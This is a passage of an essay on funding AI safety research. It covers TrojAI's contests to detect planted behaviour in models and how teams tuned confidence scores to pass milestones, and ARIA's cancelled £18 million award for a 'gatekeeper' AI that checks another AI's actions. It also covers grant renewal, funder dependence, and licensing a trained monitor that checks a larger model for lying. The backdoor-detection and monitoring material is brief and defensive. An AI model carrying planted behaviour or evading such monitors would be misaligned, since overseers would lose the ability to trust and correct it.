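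If the theorists write their proof in a language that a proof checker accepts, the reviewers needn't spend two days looking for mistakes. They still have to judge whether the theorem answers the original question, just as ARIA's red team has to look for gaps in a specification. Proofs are also getting easier to produce. In a benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs from specifications alone for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language and 27 percent in another. A gate that counted theorems would therefore reward the part of the work that AI can increasingly do.

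### How teams game milestones, and what helps

A team can honestly meet a milestone without making the progress that the milestone was meant to measure. In TrojAI's early rounds, each detector gave a probability that a model contained planted behaviour, and the programme scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Guessing 50 percent every time scored about 0.69, and the target was 0.345 or lower.

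Suppose a detector is right about nine models in ten and always reports 99 percent confidence. It scores 0.47 and fails. If it makes the same judgements but caps its confidence at 90 percent, it scores 0.33 and passes. Its confidence now matches its accuracy better, but it is no better at telling planted models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues describe teams spending considerable time on adjustments like this. The programme eventually adopted a measure that depends only on how well a detector ranks planted models above clean ones.

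Held-out tests are the best protection against methods that work only on familiar cases. TrojAI gave teams one set of models for practice and kept two other sets hidden on government computers, where the teams' submitted software ran without internet access. In one round, a team's early submissions did very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the target.

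A team that takes a hidden test often enough can learn it from the scores, because each score shows which changes helped. TrojAI teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so the programme kept its third set to check for this. Reese and colleagues found no sign of it in the submissions they examined. A small funder could get most of the same protection by allowing a single attempt.

A fixed target may also have given teams room to explore. Once they had met the target for a round, they tended to try more experimental methods, which usually scored worse. A team that had to keep improving its score to stay funded might not have taken that risk.

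Criteria fixed in advance prevent a team from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. AI experiments need this protection more than most because they are so easy to repeat. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. The same problem could make the 20-case gate unreliable. If a team tries ten variants of a method, each with a true detection rate of 60 percent, and their results vary independently, at least one will find 15 or more of the 20 cases about 74 percent of the time. Similar variants would tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers that figure, but the best of the ten would still look better than it is.

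Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, and suggests that funders consider requiring it. Researchers can still change the plan if they state the rule for doing so beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if pilot scores exceed 90 percent. A team could still explore widely and then register only the version that worked. To discourage this, Vaccaro would have researchers disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Disclosure depends on their honesty, whereas a held-out test makes it much harder to benefit from a lucky choice. A funder that can afford only one of the two should choose the held-out test.

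Criteria can be fixed for one phase and changed for the next. ARIA's blue teams have a declared specification to meet in each cycle and choose a new target when the cycle ends. This lets them respond to what they learn without changing the test mid-cycle.

Outside reviewers help most where no score exists, but they may have conflicts of interest and can delay decisions. The fusion programme struggled to find experts without conflicts because so many already worked with the companies. AI safety is also a small field, and a reviewer may be a former colleague of the team or a rival for the same grant. Hsu and colleagues report that fusion companies valued the reviewers' advice, but that several complained about broad questions beyond the agreed criteria, which delayed the decision. A funder can reduce such delays by asking reviewers to judge the milestone first, against the written criteria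 and by a fixed date, and to send any wider advice to the team afterwards.

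## A gate overtaken by events: ARIA's £18 million award

Clear criteria help a funder judge a team's work, but the funder may still decide it no longer wants that work. ARIA did so in 2025, in the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme. It had planned to pay a few teams to write proposals and then award £18 million to a single organisation. It cancelled the competition before choosing a winner, so there was no signed grant to terminate.

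The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another AI system's proposed actions. For an electricity grid, for example, one strand would supply tools for describing the grid mathematically and stating what counts as safe. The machine-learning strand would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to help engineers write that description, propose ways of running the grid and prove that a proposal was safe. A third strand would test the system in industry.

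### Paying for a plan

ARIA (2024) first asked for expressions of interest in running the machine-learning organisation. On 2 April 2025, it offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for 3.5 months. An even split among five teams would give each £200,000, about a ninetieth of the main award.

The money paid for planning, and ARIA described the first phase's deliverables as "functionally equivalent" to the second-phase application. Teams could also discuss their ideas at least twice with the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. ARIA hoped this would produce more thoughtful proposals and reduce the risk of the large award. But ARIA would still have compared plans at the gate, much as in unpaid screening, and no team had to show that its approach worked.

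ARIA published the second-phase call on 25 June and asked for applications of 30 to 50 pages, with up to ten on the research. Applicants had to list the hypotheses they would test and explain why each was promising and difficult. ARIA encouraged them to list many and expected them to drop most. They also had to propose a measure of progress for each of the strand's four technical objectives and use off-the-shelf tools to establish a baseline for it. They then had to forecast how each measure would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work.

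Up to 40 pages of each application covered the organisation. The research could produce capabilities that were dangerous in the wrong hands, so ARIA wanted a UK non-profit with strong security, a board committed to the public interest and a process for deciding what to release. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but could not hold the grant themselves. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million from other sources, a fifth of ARIA's award. Donors could make their pledges conditional on ARIA's decision, but each team still had to find willing donors.

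Teams without first-phase money could apply on the same terms. Those that missed the first deadline could also send a three-page proposal by 17 August. ARIA would not pay for these teams' planning, but its programme team would meet those whose proposals were good enough. Applications closed on 1 October. ARIA planned to interview a shortlist in November and fund the winner from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. It had warned in April that it might fund nobody if it was not confident enough in any team.

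### Stopping the competition

Dalrymple gave the explanation on 28 November 2025 in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without it.

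Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would "more likely than not" choose no team. One of them, the chief technology officer Ant Rowstron, suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple said he had not thought of stopping so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive, Ilan Gur.

Unlike the corporate managers Kerr and colleagues describe, Dalrymple was willing to stop part of a programme he had designed. It probably helped that ARIA had not yet chosen a team and that the money stayed in his programme. ARIA also has little reason to spend money just to use up its budget. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) explains that the agency does not try to maximise spending against its authorised limit. It spent £152.3 million that year out of a possible £183.9 million.

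ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling strand, which is building open-source software that AI agents can use to write mathematical models and proofs. The tools were originally meant for controlling physical systems such as grids. With the extra money, ARIA widened their scope to areas such as software and hardware verification. By May 2026 it had allocated all of the strand's funding.

ARIA also changed the applications strand. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of using powerful AI, partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. ARIA dropped the planned second phase for physical systems but let the first-phase projects finish, and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and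 built mathematical models of the chains. It is now working with industrial partners, so its first-phase work was useful for more than applying to the second phase. ARIA has since turned the strand towards cybersecurity and chosen eight projects, which share £22 million.

ARIA's page of funded projects lists the leaders of 22 theory projects but names none of the machine-learning teams, and gives their number only as "up to 5". The costs discussed below are therefore estimates based on the terms of the competition, and could not be checked against the teams' own accounts.

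### How much staging saved

On the favourable reading, staging worked as intended, because ARIA offered no more than £1 million for the first phase and kept £18 million free for work it now thought more valuable. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, describes the freedom to stop projects and redirect funding as "the essence of good stewardship of public money".

But the saving was probably smaller than £18 million, because ARIA can also end a grant after signing it. Suppose it had held a single competition, signed the full award on 1 July 2025 and changed its mind on 1 October. With the 60 days' notice in its standard agreement, the grant would have ended on 30 November. At a steady £750,000 a month, ARIA would have spent £3.75 million, plus some cancellation costs. The two-phase design saved about £2.75 million compared with that, and spared a new organisation from hiring people and then dismissing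 them within five months.

That calculation assumes that ARIA would have ended a running grant as readily as it ended a competition. The Advanced Technology Program's record suggests that officials seldom end running grants for technical reasons. If ARIA would have let the grant run, the first phase saved much more than calculated.

ARIA changed its mind because of information from other people's AI models, and it would have learned the same thing if it had spent those months waiting and paid nobody to plan. The £1 million mainly bought readiness. If frontier models had improved more slowly, several teams would have had detailed plans, possible donors and a good idea of whom to hire. That readiness was worth something when ARIA offered the money, even though ARIA turned out not to need it.

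The less favourable reading is that ARIA asked teams to put effort into a decision that their work could not affect. The funded teams received at least some pay for their planning. A team without first-phase money that did the same planning would have spent between 3.5 and 7 unpaid months of one person's time. Outside the teams, donors had to consider promising £3.6 million, and ARIA ideally wanted letters from researchers committing to join if the team won.

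The warning that ARIA might fund nobody doesn't fully answer this complaint. It concerned ARIA's confidence in the teams, so a strong team could reasonably have thought a better application would reduce the risk. The warning didn't mention that progress elsewhere could make all the teams unnecessary. ARIA has since used broader wording in its cybersecurity call, reserving the right to make no awards, pause the call or close it early.

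### Project failure and premise failure

A project fails its gate when the evidence shows that the team's idea, plan or work isn't good enough. It can also lose its case for funding when a premise fails, meaning that something the funder assumed about the rest of the world turns out to be false. ARIA had assumed that developing these capabilities would require a dedicated team. Once it stopped believing this, every applicant lost its case for funding, however good its plan was.

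Premise failure makes success less valuable, even if it remains just as likely. In the earlier worked example, a project that passed the gate had about a 31 percent chance of producing something worth £4 million, so its £450,000 main phase returned £1.23 million on average. Suppose that general AI progress will soon deliver most of the same benefit anyway, so the team's success would add only £1 million. With the same chance of success, the average return falls to about £308,000, which is less than the main phase costs, so the funder should stop.

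A team can meet an ordinary milestone even when progress in general models has made its work almost redundant. Suppose a team promises to raise the share of safety proofs that an AI system completes from 40 to 80 percent, when everyone expects off-the-shelf models to reach 60 percent without its help. If those models reach 78 percent instead, the team can meet its milestone with a system only 2 points better. To detect this, a funder has to measure the gap between the team's system and the best general model available on the day of the decision.

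A funder can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether an excellent application would have won. If so, the stop reflects on the applicants. ARIA's case was mostly a premise failure, but perhaps not entirely, because "more likely than not" leaves a real chance that ARIA would have chosen someone.

That chance is a reason to doubt that ARIA should have stopped when it did. The first-phase teams must have been close to finishing, and reading their proposals would have cost little compared with £18 million. Some of the contents were also relevant to the premise. The baselines would have shown how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and the forecasts would have separated each team's contribution from general progress. But a team asking for £18 million has little reason to report that its work will soon be unnecessary, and Dalrymple may already have known the main plans from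 his meetings with the teams. Each further week would also have meant more work for the applicants on proposals that would probably fail.

Another objection is that better frontier models don't create a trustworthy institution, yet ARIA cancelled the institution along with the research. Most of the pages ARIA asked for were about the institution. The two were closely linked, though, because ARIA wanted strict governance for an organisation that would develop dangerous capabilities before others had them. If companies were about to release similar capabilities anyway, the new organisation would have had less to guard. The tooling strand still includes work on how society should govern such systems, but as a research topic rather than through the independent non-profit ARIA had planned.

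Later evidence gives Dalrymple's forecast some support. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The test is good evidence about programming but weaker evidence about helping experts to describe a grid or a supply chain correctly. ARIA is still funding research on how people and AI systems can do that together.

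### What a fair agreement would say about such stops

Researchers can't protect themselves from a failed premise by doing better work, and the funder can usually watch for one more easily. A fair agreement would therefore start by listing the funder's main premises and what would count against them. ARIA could have written, for example, that it would cancel the second phase if off-the-shelf models reached an agreed level on three of the four technical measures by 1 September. It could then have tested each new model itself when it was released. Applicants would have known the risk, and ARIA would not have had to rely on them to report a failed premise.

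ARIA's account suggests that the evidence built up over a year, and Dalrymple reasonably wanted to see a trend across four or five models before acting. But ARIA could have reviewed the premise before opening the second call in June, and again in August, and warned applicants if its doubts were growing. Even a message like "we now think there is a one-in-three chance that we will cancel this" would have helped a small team decide whether to spend September on its application.

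No list will cover everything, so the funder also needs a general right to stop. But it could then describe a budget cut or a change of taste as a change in the world. One protection is to make stopping for unlisted reasons more expensive. If a listed premise fails, the funder pays for work done up to the stop and for a short wind-down. If it stops for any other reason unrelated to the team's performance, it pays a larger sum fixed in advance. In either case, it should not reclaim money that the team spent properly.

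Applicants without a grant have no agreement to protect them, so the competition's rules would have to. ARIA could have asked only a provisional winner to find the £3.6 million, sparing the other teams and their donors the effort. It could also have promised a fixed payment to shortlisted teams without first-phase money if it cancelled for reasons unrelated to their proposals. Paying three such teams £50,000 each would have cost less than 1 percent of the award. Limiting the payment to a shortlist would discourage people from applying just to collect it.

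A team also needs to be able to explain why the second phase was cancelled, because on a list of past grants a cancellation looks much the same whether the idea was bad or the funder changed its mind. Dalrymple's unusually frank interview would help any team that could point to it. It would help more to send each first-phase team a short letter stating that ARIA had not stopped because of the team's work. ARIA did let applicants publish their answers on governance, so others could benefit from that part of their planning.

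These terms matter more the faster AI progresses. ARIA's competition would have taken nine months from the first call to the planned start of research. If AI progress became twice as fast, the field would change as much during a competition of that length as it previously did in 18 months, and the research would still have two years to run.

A funder can respond by choosing teams faster, signing for shorter phases and checking its assumptions every few months. It need not do this equally for all research. Projects made up of well-specified tasks, like writing code to a fixed specification or raising a score on a known test, are probably the most at risk of being overtaken by events. Theorists trying to work out what "safe" should mean in a new setting don't yet have such a task, so a funder can probably leave them alone for longer.

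## Follow-on grants and dependence on a few funders

A team can pass every gate in its award and still run out of money when the award ends. To continue, it usually needs a follow-on grant, and in AI safety only a few organisations are likely to pay for one. How much power this gives them over the research depends on the team's independence, which three tests make easier to judge:

- Question test: can the group choose its next question, even if no funder has asked for it?
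- Publication test: can the group publish a result that a funder would dislike?
- Survival test: could the group carry on after losing its largest funder?

A group that fails the survival test may also hold back on the other two, because its largest funder could force it to close by not renewing its grant.

### Publishing and surviving

Government grants can leave teams fairly free to publish. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s standard agreement for DSIT-funded projects counts publication costs as eligible spending and doesn't require DSIT to approve papers. But a team is in default if a director or employee "brings the Authority into disrepute", and DSIT decides whether that has happened. DSIT probably wouldn't use the clause against an awkward experiment, but a group that wanted to attack the government's AI policy would have more reason to worry. Other funders in the coalition may be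 stricter. AISI told applicants that limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and advised them to check before releasing results.

Some groups criticise their main funder without apparent harm. In the comments on a 2022 forum post by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, someone who appears to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that the institute had published a lot of criticism of Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder. The commenter didn't think this had made further grants less likely. This is the impression of one well-known group, and a new team with a single grant might not take the risk. The commenter also suggested that groups publicly state their reservations about a funder when they accept its money, so that later criticism would surprise nobody and outsiders could see whether the funder punished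 it.

A group can work out mostly by arithmetic whether it would survive losing its largest funder. Suppose it spends £30,000 a month and has £90,000 in reserve. It loses that funder but keeps all its staff and its other funding.

| Largest funder's share of costs | Monthly shortfall | Months until the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £30,000 | 3 |
| 60% | £18,000 | 5 |
| 40% | £12,000 | 7.5 |
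| 25% | £7,500 | 12 |

The group has to last until another funder pays, which can take months. First-stage applications to the Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025. AISI had planned to notify successful applicants in November, but the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A team that started work on 1 March and claimed in arrears might have received its first payment in mid-May, eight months after the application deadline. The group in the table could wait that long only if the funder it lost had paid less than about 38 percent of its costs. It would also need a suitable competition open at the right time.

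Staff may leave before the reserve runs out. If each member of a three-person team has a 20 percent chance of taking another job during the gap, and they decide independently, the chance that all three stay is only 51 percent. Losing one person may end a project if nobody else understands their part of the work.

### How renewal steers research

A funder can influence what a group studies next without giving any instructions. Suppose a team believes it has a 40 percent chance of renewal if it pursues the question it finds most important, and a 60 percent chance if it picks one closer to the funder's published priorities. If the grant pays everyone's salary, switching questions cuts the team's risk of closing from 60 to 40 percent. A team with other income would lose much less if the funder refused renewal, so it could more easily pursue the question it finds most important.

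The mix of research can change even if every team ignores this incentive and nobody tells them what to study. If 100 teams always follow the funder's taste and 100 never do, about 22 of the first group and 6 of the second will remain after three renewals at the same odds. The independent-minded teams will have gone from half of the field to less than a quarter.

These odds are invented, and the real difference may be small. The funder's taste may also be better than the team's. But applicants get many chances to learn what a funder likes. AISI's research sponsors helped shortlisted Alignment Project applicants, which probably improved many proposals. It also taught applicants how AISI thinks about the problem, and they will remember that when they write their next proposal.

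The effect is weaker when funders disagree. A theorist whose approach one funder dislikes can apply to another, provided the other funder has its own advisers and money.

### When the next round doesn't come

A team that does good work on exactly what its funder wants may still find no grant to apply for. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes an unusually competitive first round of the Alignment Project, with more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had written that about 100 were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. New partners then added £12 million to the original £15 million.

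The AI Security Institute (AISI) also announced that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on its project page. The change affected the 41 shortlisted teams that had missed out and could have revised their proposals for the next round. It could also have hurt the winners, because a six-month project that began in March would have ended in August, when its team might have hoped to apply again. A university group could perhaps apply for one of the academic grants instead, but a small non-profit might not qualify.

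AISI planned a second phase for an earlier programme. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (October 2024), published under AISI's former name, the AI Safety Institute, invited proposals on protecting society from the effects of AI, for example in health care or critical infrastructure. The first phase would fund exploratory work, and one of its main criteria for success was identifying promising directions for larger grants in phase two. Details of how to get those grants would follow at "a later date".

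The government's launch announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, put the first phase at £4 million, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The rest of the £8.5 million fund was to follow in later phases. AISI selected 20 projects, but its AI Security Institute grants page mentions no second phase. A later version of the page, copied in Granted AI's *AISI AI Safety Challenge Fund*, still refers to "the first 20 projects" and lists all of AISI's programmes as closed. So the second phase apparently never opened, and it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million. AISI encouraged unsuccessful first-phase applicants to try the Alignment Project, but a team that had spent its first award studying risks to hospitals might have had little to offer a fund for alignment research.

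A fund can also survive while its priorities change. AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

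The Forum later announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. It planned to use the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" research on urgent bottlenecks. A team with a broad theoretical programme would have had a worse chance of further support, however good its results. The change of manager also removed a layer between the companies and the researchers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the companies chose projects to suit themselves, but an applicant who wanted to criticise one of them might reasonably have preferred the old arrangement.

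The FTX Future Fund collapsed much more suddenly. It was a charitable fund financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that the fund launched in February 2022 and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team resigned the same day, and Beckstead and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

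Korbinian Kettnaker had just started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, and his promised grant of $158,000 had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and he left the next day. He had been there only a few months, so his results can't have been the reason.

Researchers who had already received their money could also lose it. A US bankruptcy court can order people to return payments made in the 90 days before a company files, so some grantees tried to give their money back and others set it aside. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gives November 2024 as the deadline for such claims, so careful recipients might have hesitated for two years to spend their grants.

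In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy offered to consider grantees stranded by the loss of FTX funding. It would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to rise, and it warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. Open Philanthropy records that its eventual payments included $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, so some of the rescue money helped people move on from the work FTX had funded. The remaining funders were becoming stricter just as more people needed them, so a group that had counted on Open Philanthropy as a backup to FTX would have found its support harder to get.

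### Permission to take other money

Grantees can protect themselves by finding a second funder before the first one leaves. The agreement for DSIT-funded Alignment Project grants makes this harder through its rules on match funding. It defines match funding as money from someone else for the part of the funded work that the grant doesn't cover.

Suppose a DSIT grant pays £20,000 of a team's £30,000 monthly costs, and a foundation offers the other £10,000. Before accepting, the team must tell DSIT the amount, purpose and source. It must also report any match funding it has applied for or intends to apply for. DSIT can then refuse "at its sole discretion", in which case the team may not take the money. AISI made this sound easier in its answers to applicants, which allowed co-funding as long as the team declared it. The agreement sets no fixed deadline for DSIT's reply, so the foundation could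 lose patience.

The rule covers only the work that DSIT is funding. The team may take money for a separate project without asking, though another clause puts it in default if it accepts funding for any purpose from an organisation whose activities DSIT reasonably thinks are likely to damage its reputation. These limits matter little to a university department with dozens of projects, but a three-person team that works full time on one project has no separate project for a second funder to support.

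Many teams won't need match funding because AISI promised to cover all their eligible costs. This is easier for them during the grant, but it leaves them with only one funder when the grant ends.

DSIT has good reasons to ask who else is paying. Two funders might cover the same salary, or a company might contribute to a study of its own product. DSIT could deal with both problems without a general veto by listing the grounds on which it may refuse permission and agreeing to answer within, say, ten working days. If it didn't reply in time, the team could accept the money.

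Under the agreement, a team with a research grant can charge DSIT for developing proposals for future research funding, but not for "petitioning" for additional money. The distinction isn't obvious, so a team would be wise to ask its grant manager before spending a month on applications.

### What other arrangements can fix

Having several funders mainly helps an organisation survive. FAR.AI, a technical safety research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI expects this mix to help it stay independent and cope with changes in funding.

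How much protection five funders give FAR.AI depends on how much each one pays, which the announcement doesn't state. If each paid a fifth, the group would be well protected against losing one. If one paid 80 percent and the others 5 percent each, it would be almost as exposed as if it had a single funder. The five also aren't entirely separate, because Schmidt Sciences contributes to the AI Safety Fund. So do AI companies whose models FAR.AI may want to criticise. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so it will need to raise much more next time just to keep everyone.

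A new funder may also be less reliable than the old one. In the same discussion of the FTX Future Fund, a commenter from Lightcone, one of the fund's grantees, said that FTX money had seemed likely to give Lightcone more freedom to pursue its own aims. That would have been a gain on the question test, but the fund collapsed within the year.

Regrantors can help a group get started. Manifund's AI safety regranting programme gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. In an earlier round, one of them, Joel Becker, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, a research organisation that has since raised more than $2 million. Four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into a much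 larger one.

Manifund picked these examples while raising money for its next round, so we can't infer from them how often such grants succeed. But they show that a small, early payment can keep someone in research long enough to attract other funders. Regranting also helps with the question test, because a team with an unfashionable idea needs to convince only one of 13 people.

Regranting helps less with a group's survival. Manifund has to raise its own budget each year, and for 2026 it hoped for between $2 million and $5 million. A successful group soon needs more than regrantors can give and has to turn to the large funders. AI companies may also have some influence. Manifund reports that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, and it now wants them to put in some of their own money. These regrantors decide as individuals, but a group investigating a particular lab might not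 want to rely on that lab's staff.

Groups with longer grants need fewer renewals. Over four years, a group on six-month grants needs seven renewals, while a group on two-year grants needs one. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the first group has a 21 percent chance of staying funded for all four years and the second has an 80 percent chance. Funders would probably be stricter about the longer grants, which would narrow the gap. Unrestricted grants, which a group can spend on any of its work, help with the question test because the group can change direction without approval.

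A very large grant can create a new kind of dependence. Timaeus joined Resolution, which also includes researchers from AISI's alignment team, according to Resolution's founding post. Resolution is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment and accepts that all of them could fail. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions are good for independence because neither depends on what the research finds.

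Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Its grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's whole first round, so few other safety funders could replace it. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has shown some success. Timaeus's researchers have gone from four small backers to one very large one. They have far more money, but they would probably do worse on the survival test if that funder left. Resolution will also pass on a small part of the grant to other alignment researchers, who may count Resolution as a new funder while still depending on Coefficient Giving.

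Passing company money through a public body is another way to protect researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, for the Alignment Project. It stated that the money would not influence the selection process and would fund more of the projects that reviewers had already assessed. The claim that OpenAI had no influence is fairly convincing for the first round, because applicants wrote their proposals before OpenAI joined and had no reason to try to please it. A researcher whose work embarrasses OpenAI is also safer asking AISI for a renewal than asking OpenAI directly.

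OpenAI still affects how much money is available. It contributed about a fifth of the total, enough for 12 projects of average size. If it left, AISI would have to find the money elsewhere or make fewer grants, and applicants in later rounds would know this. AISI also has a relationship with the companies that it would not want to lose, including priority access to their best models. A public body can therefore protect a researcher who criticizes the companies only as far as it is willing to annoy them itself.

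### The funders' side

All of these arrangements reduce a funder's control, and sometimes the funder should keep it. Even careful funders back the wrong projects, as the venture firm in Kerr and colleagues' study did, and they can correct the mistake at renewal. A group that expects its grant to continue whatever happens also has less reason to notice that its idea has failed.

Renewals also leave less money for new ideas. A funder that has £5 million a year and pays ten groups £500,000 each can't support anyone new if it renews them all, but renewing only six leaves room for four newcomers. Howell's energy study found that first awards helped newcomers most, so protecting existing groups could do more harm than good. Some groups should close, so failing the survival test doesn't always mean the funder did something wrong.

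Donors and taxpayers pay partly for a funder's judgment about which research to support. A foundation should be free to stop funding a line of research if it has good reasons to think it is a dead end. It is a problem, though, if the foundation refuses a renewal because the results were unwelcome, or if researchers believe that it will. Written reasons for each refusal would help researchers tell the two cases apart, as would a second opinion from someone who played no part in the original award.

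Open Philanthropy counted stability and continuity as benefits when it compared applications from FTX grantees, but it didn't guarantee funding to any of them. This was a sensible compromise. A funder could do the same for its own grantees and decide on renewals about six months before their money runs out, so that those it refuses have time to look elsewhere. For very short grants, deciding that early would leave almost no work to judge, and the funder would have to pay for the gap in funding instead.

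The funder could also set money aside for renewals when it makes the first awards. The Systemic Safety grants show that announcing such a reserve isn't enough, so the funder would have to commit to spending it by a certain date. This would leave less money for other applicants. If the Alignment Project had held back £7 million of its £27 million, it could have made about 15 fewer first awards. With more than 800 applications, AISI might reasonably have preferred to fund those 15 teams.

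## What a small research group can license, and what its grants allow

A group that wants to depend less on grant renewals can try to earn money by licensing work it has already done. This looks attractive because the group can license the same work to many customers and still own it. But the group needs a product that customers can't easily copy, and its grant terms must allow it to sell licenses.

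### What there is to license

Suppose the two researchers looking for a lie-detection signal find one. After two years they have code, test cases, a paper describing the method, and a trained monitor, which is a small model that checks a larger one for signs of lying. They also know a lot about making the method work. Companies might pay for some of this, but they could use the rest for free.

| Product | What a customer would pay for | Main difficulty |
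|---|---|---|
| Software | Permission to run and adapt the code | Others can write their own version from the paper |
| Test set | Cases that no developer has trained on | One leak can ruin it |
| Trained monitor | A copy, or access over the internet | It may stop working when the customer changes its model |
| Patent | Permission to use the invention | The group must apply before it publishes |
| Know-how | Practical details that are missing from the paper | It leaves when the researchers do |
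| Published idea or theorem | Usually nothing | Anyone can use it |

Copyright covers the team's code but not the idea behind it, so a company with good engineers could read the paper and build its own detector. A patent can cover the method, but UK law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and a group that publishes before it applies usually can't get a UK patent. Theorists are in the worst position because they can't charge anyone for using their theorem, though it may do more for safety than any software.

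A group without a patent may still be able to license its work. AUTM, the association of university licensing managers, found in its 2022 US survey that patents made up a smaller share of licensing activity than most of its members would have guessed. In 2025, one university signed 141 copyright licences, a category that includes software and data, according to the University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization*.

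### Kinds of licence

An exclusive licence lets only one customer use the work, and often bars even the group that made it from using it. Customers pay more for this because their rivals can't have the same thing. With a non-exclusive licence, the group can license the work to as many customers as it likes, usually at a lower price each.

A field-limited licence covers only one kind of use. The lie-detection team could sell a bank the exclusive right to use its monitor on customer-service chatbots, and sell a hospital group the exclusive right to use it on AI medical assistants. A dual licence makes the work free for researchers, so outsiders can check it, while companies pay. The group then has to decide who counts as a researcher, for example whether an AI company's safety team should get a free copy for a study it plans to publish.

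Groups can also earn money from consulting and commissioned research, which people sometimes confuse with licensing. In consulting, they sell their time and advice. In commissioned research, a customer pays for new work that it has specified, and it often owns the result. Income from both stops when the researchers stop working, whereas a licence can keep bringing in income from finished work, at least until customers need an update.

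A group can also set up a spin-out, a company that develops its research into a product, and sell shares in it to investors. AISI offered Alignment Project applicants access to private investment for "commercial alignment solutions" alongside its grants. An online forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, gives the investment range as $100,000 for a very young company up to $1–2 million. A spin-out still needs the right to use the research, so its investors will want to read the agreement for the grant that funded it.

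### What the Alignment Project lets a team sell

The standard agreement for DSIT-funded projects lets the team own everything it produces and keep whatever it owned before. In return, DSIT gets a free, worldwide licence to use the material and to pass that right on to others. The team can't withdraw the licence, which also covers publishing the material and selling it, or products that contain it, to anyone.

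The team can therefore no longer promise a customer that nobody else will have its work. Suppose a company would pay £100,000 to be the only user of the lie-detection monitor, or £20,000 to be one of several. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that DSIT will pass the monitor to a rival, an exclusive licence is worth about £80,000 to it. A cautious company might offer just £20,000, because DSIT doesn't have to tell the team when it passes the monitor on.

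The licence may be narrower than this. It lets DSIT use the material only "for the purpose of supporting other projects", which could mean other government-funded research or almost any project. It also does not specify what the team must hand over, so if the agreed deliverables are a report and some test results, DSIT may never receive the monitor itself. A customer considering a large payment would still want a lawyer's opinion.

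In another respect the licence is surprisingly broad. It covers all material the team produces during the funding period, including work outside the funded project. If a researcher writes an unrelated program at weekends and the group owns it, DSIT could arguably use that too. The agreement treats such work as the team's background property, but that only determines who owns it, and DSIT could still have a licence to use it. DSIT may not have intended this, and a team with a valuable side project should ask before signing.

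The funded work must also be "research-based and non-commercial", and the team must not use the grant to subsidise any other business. The team can do separate work for paying customers, but it has to keep the costs separate. For example, if the grant pays all of a researcher's salary, that researcher can't spend Fridays installing the monitor for a bank.

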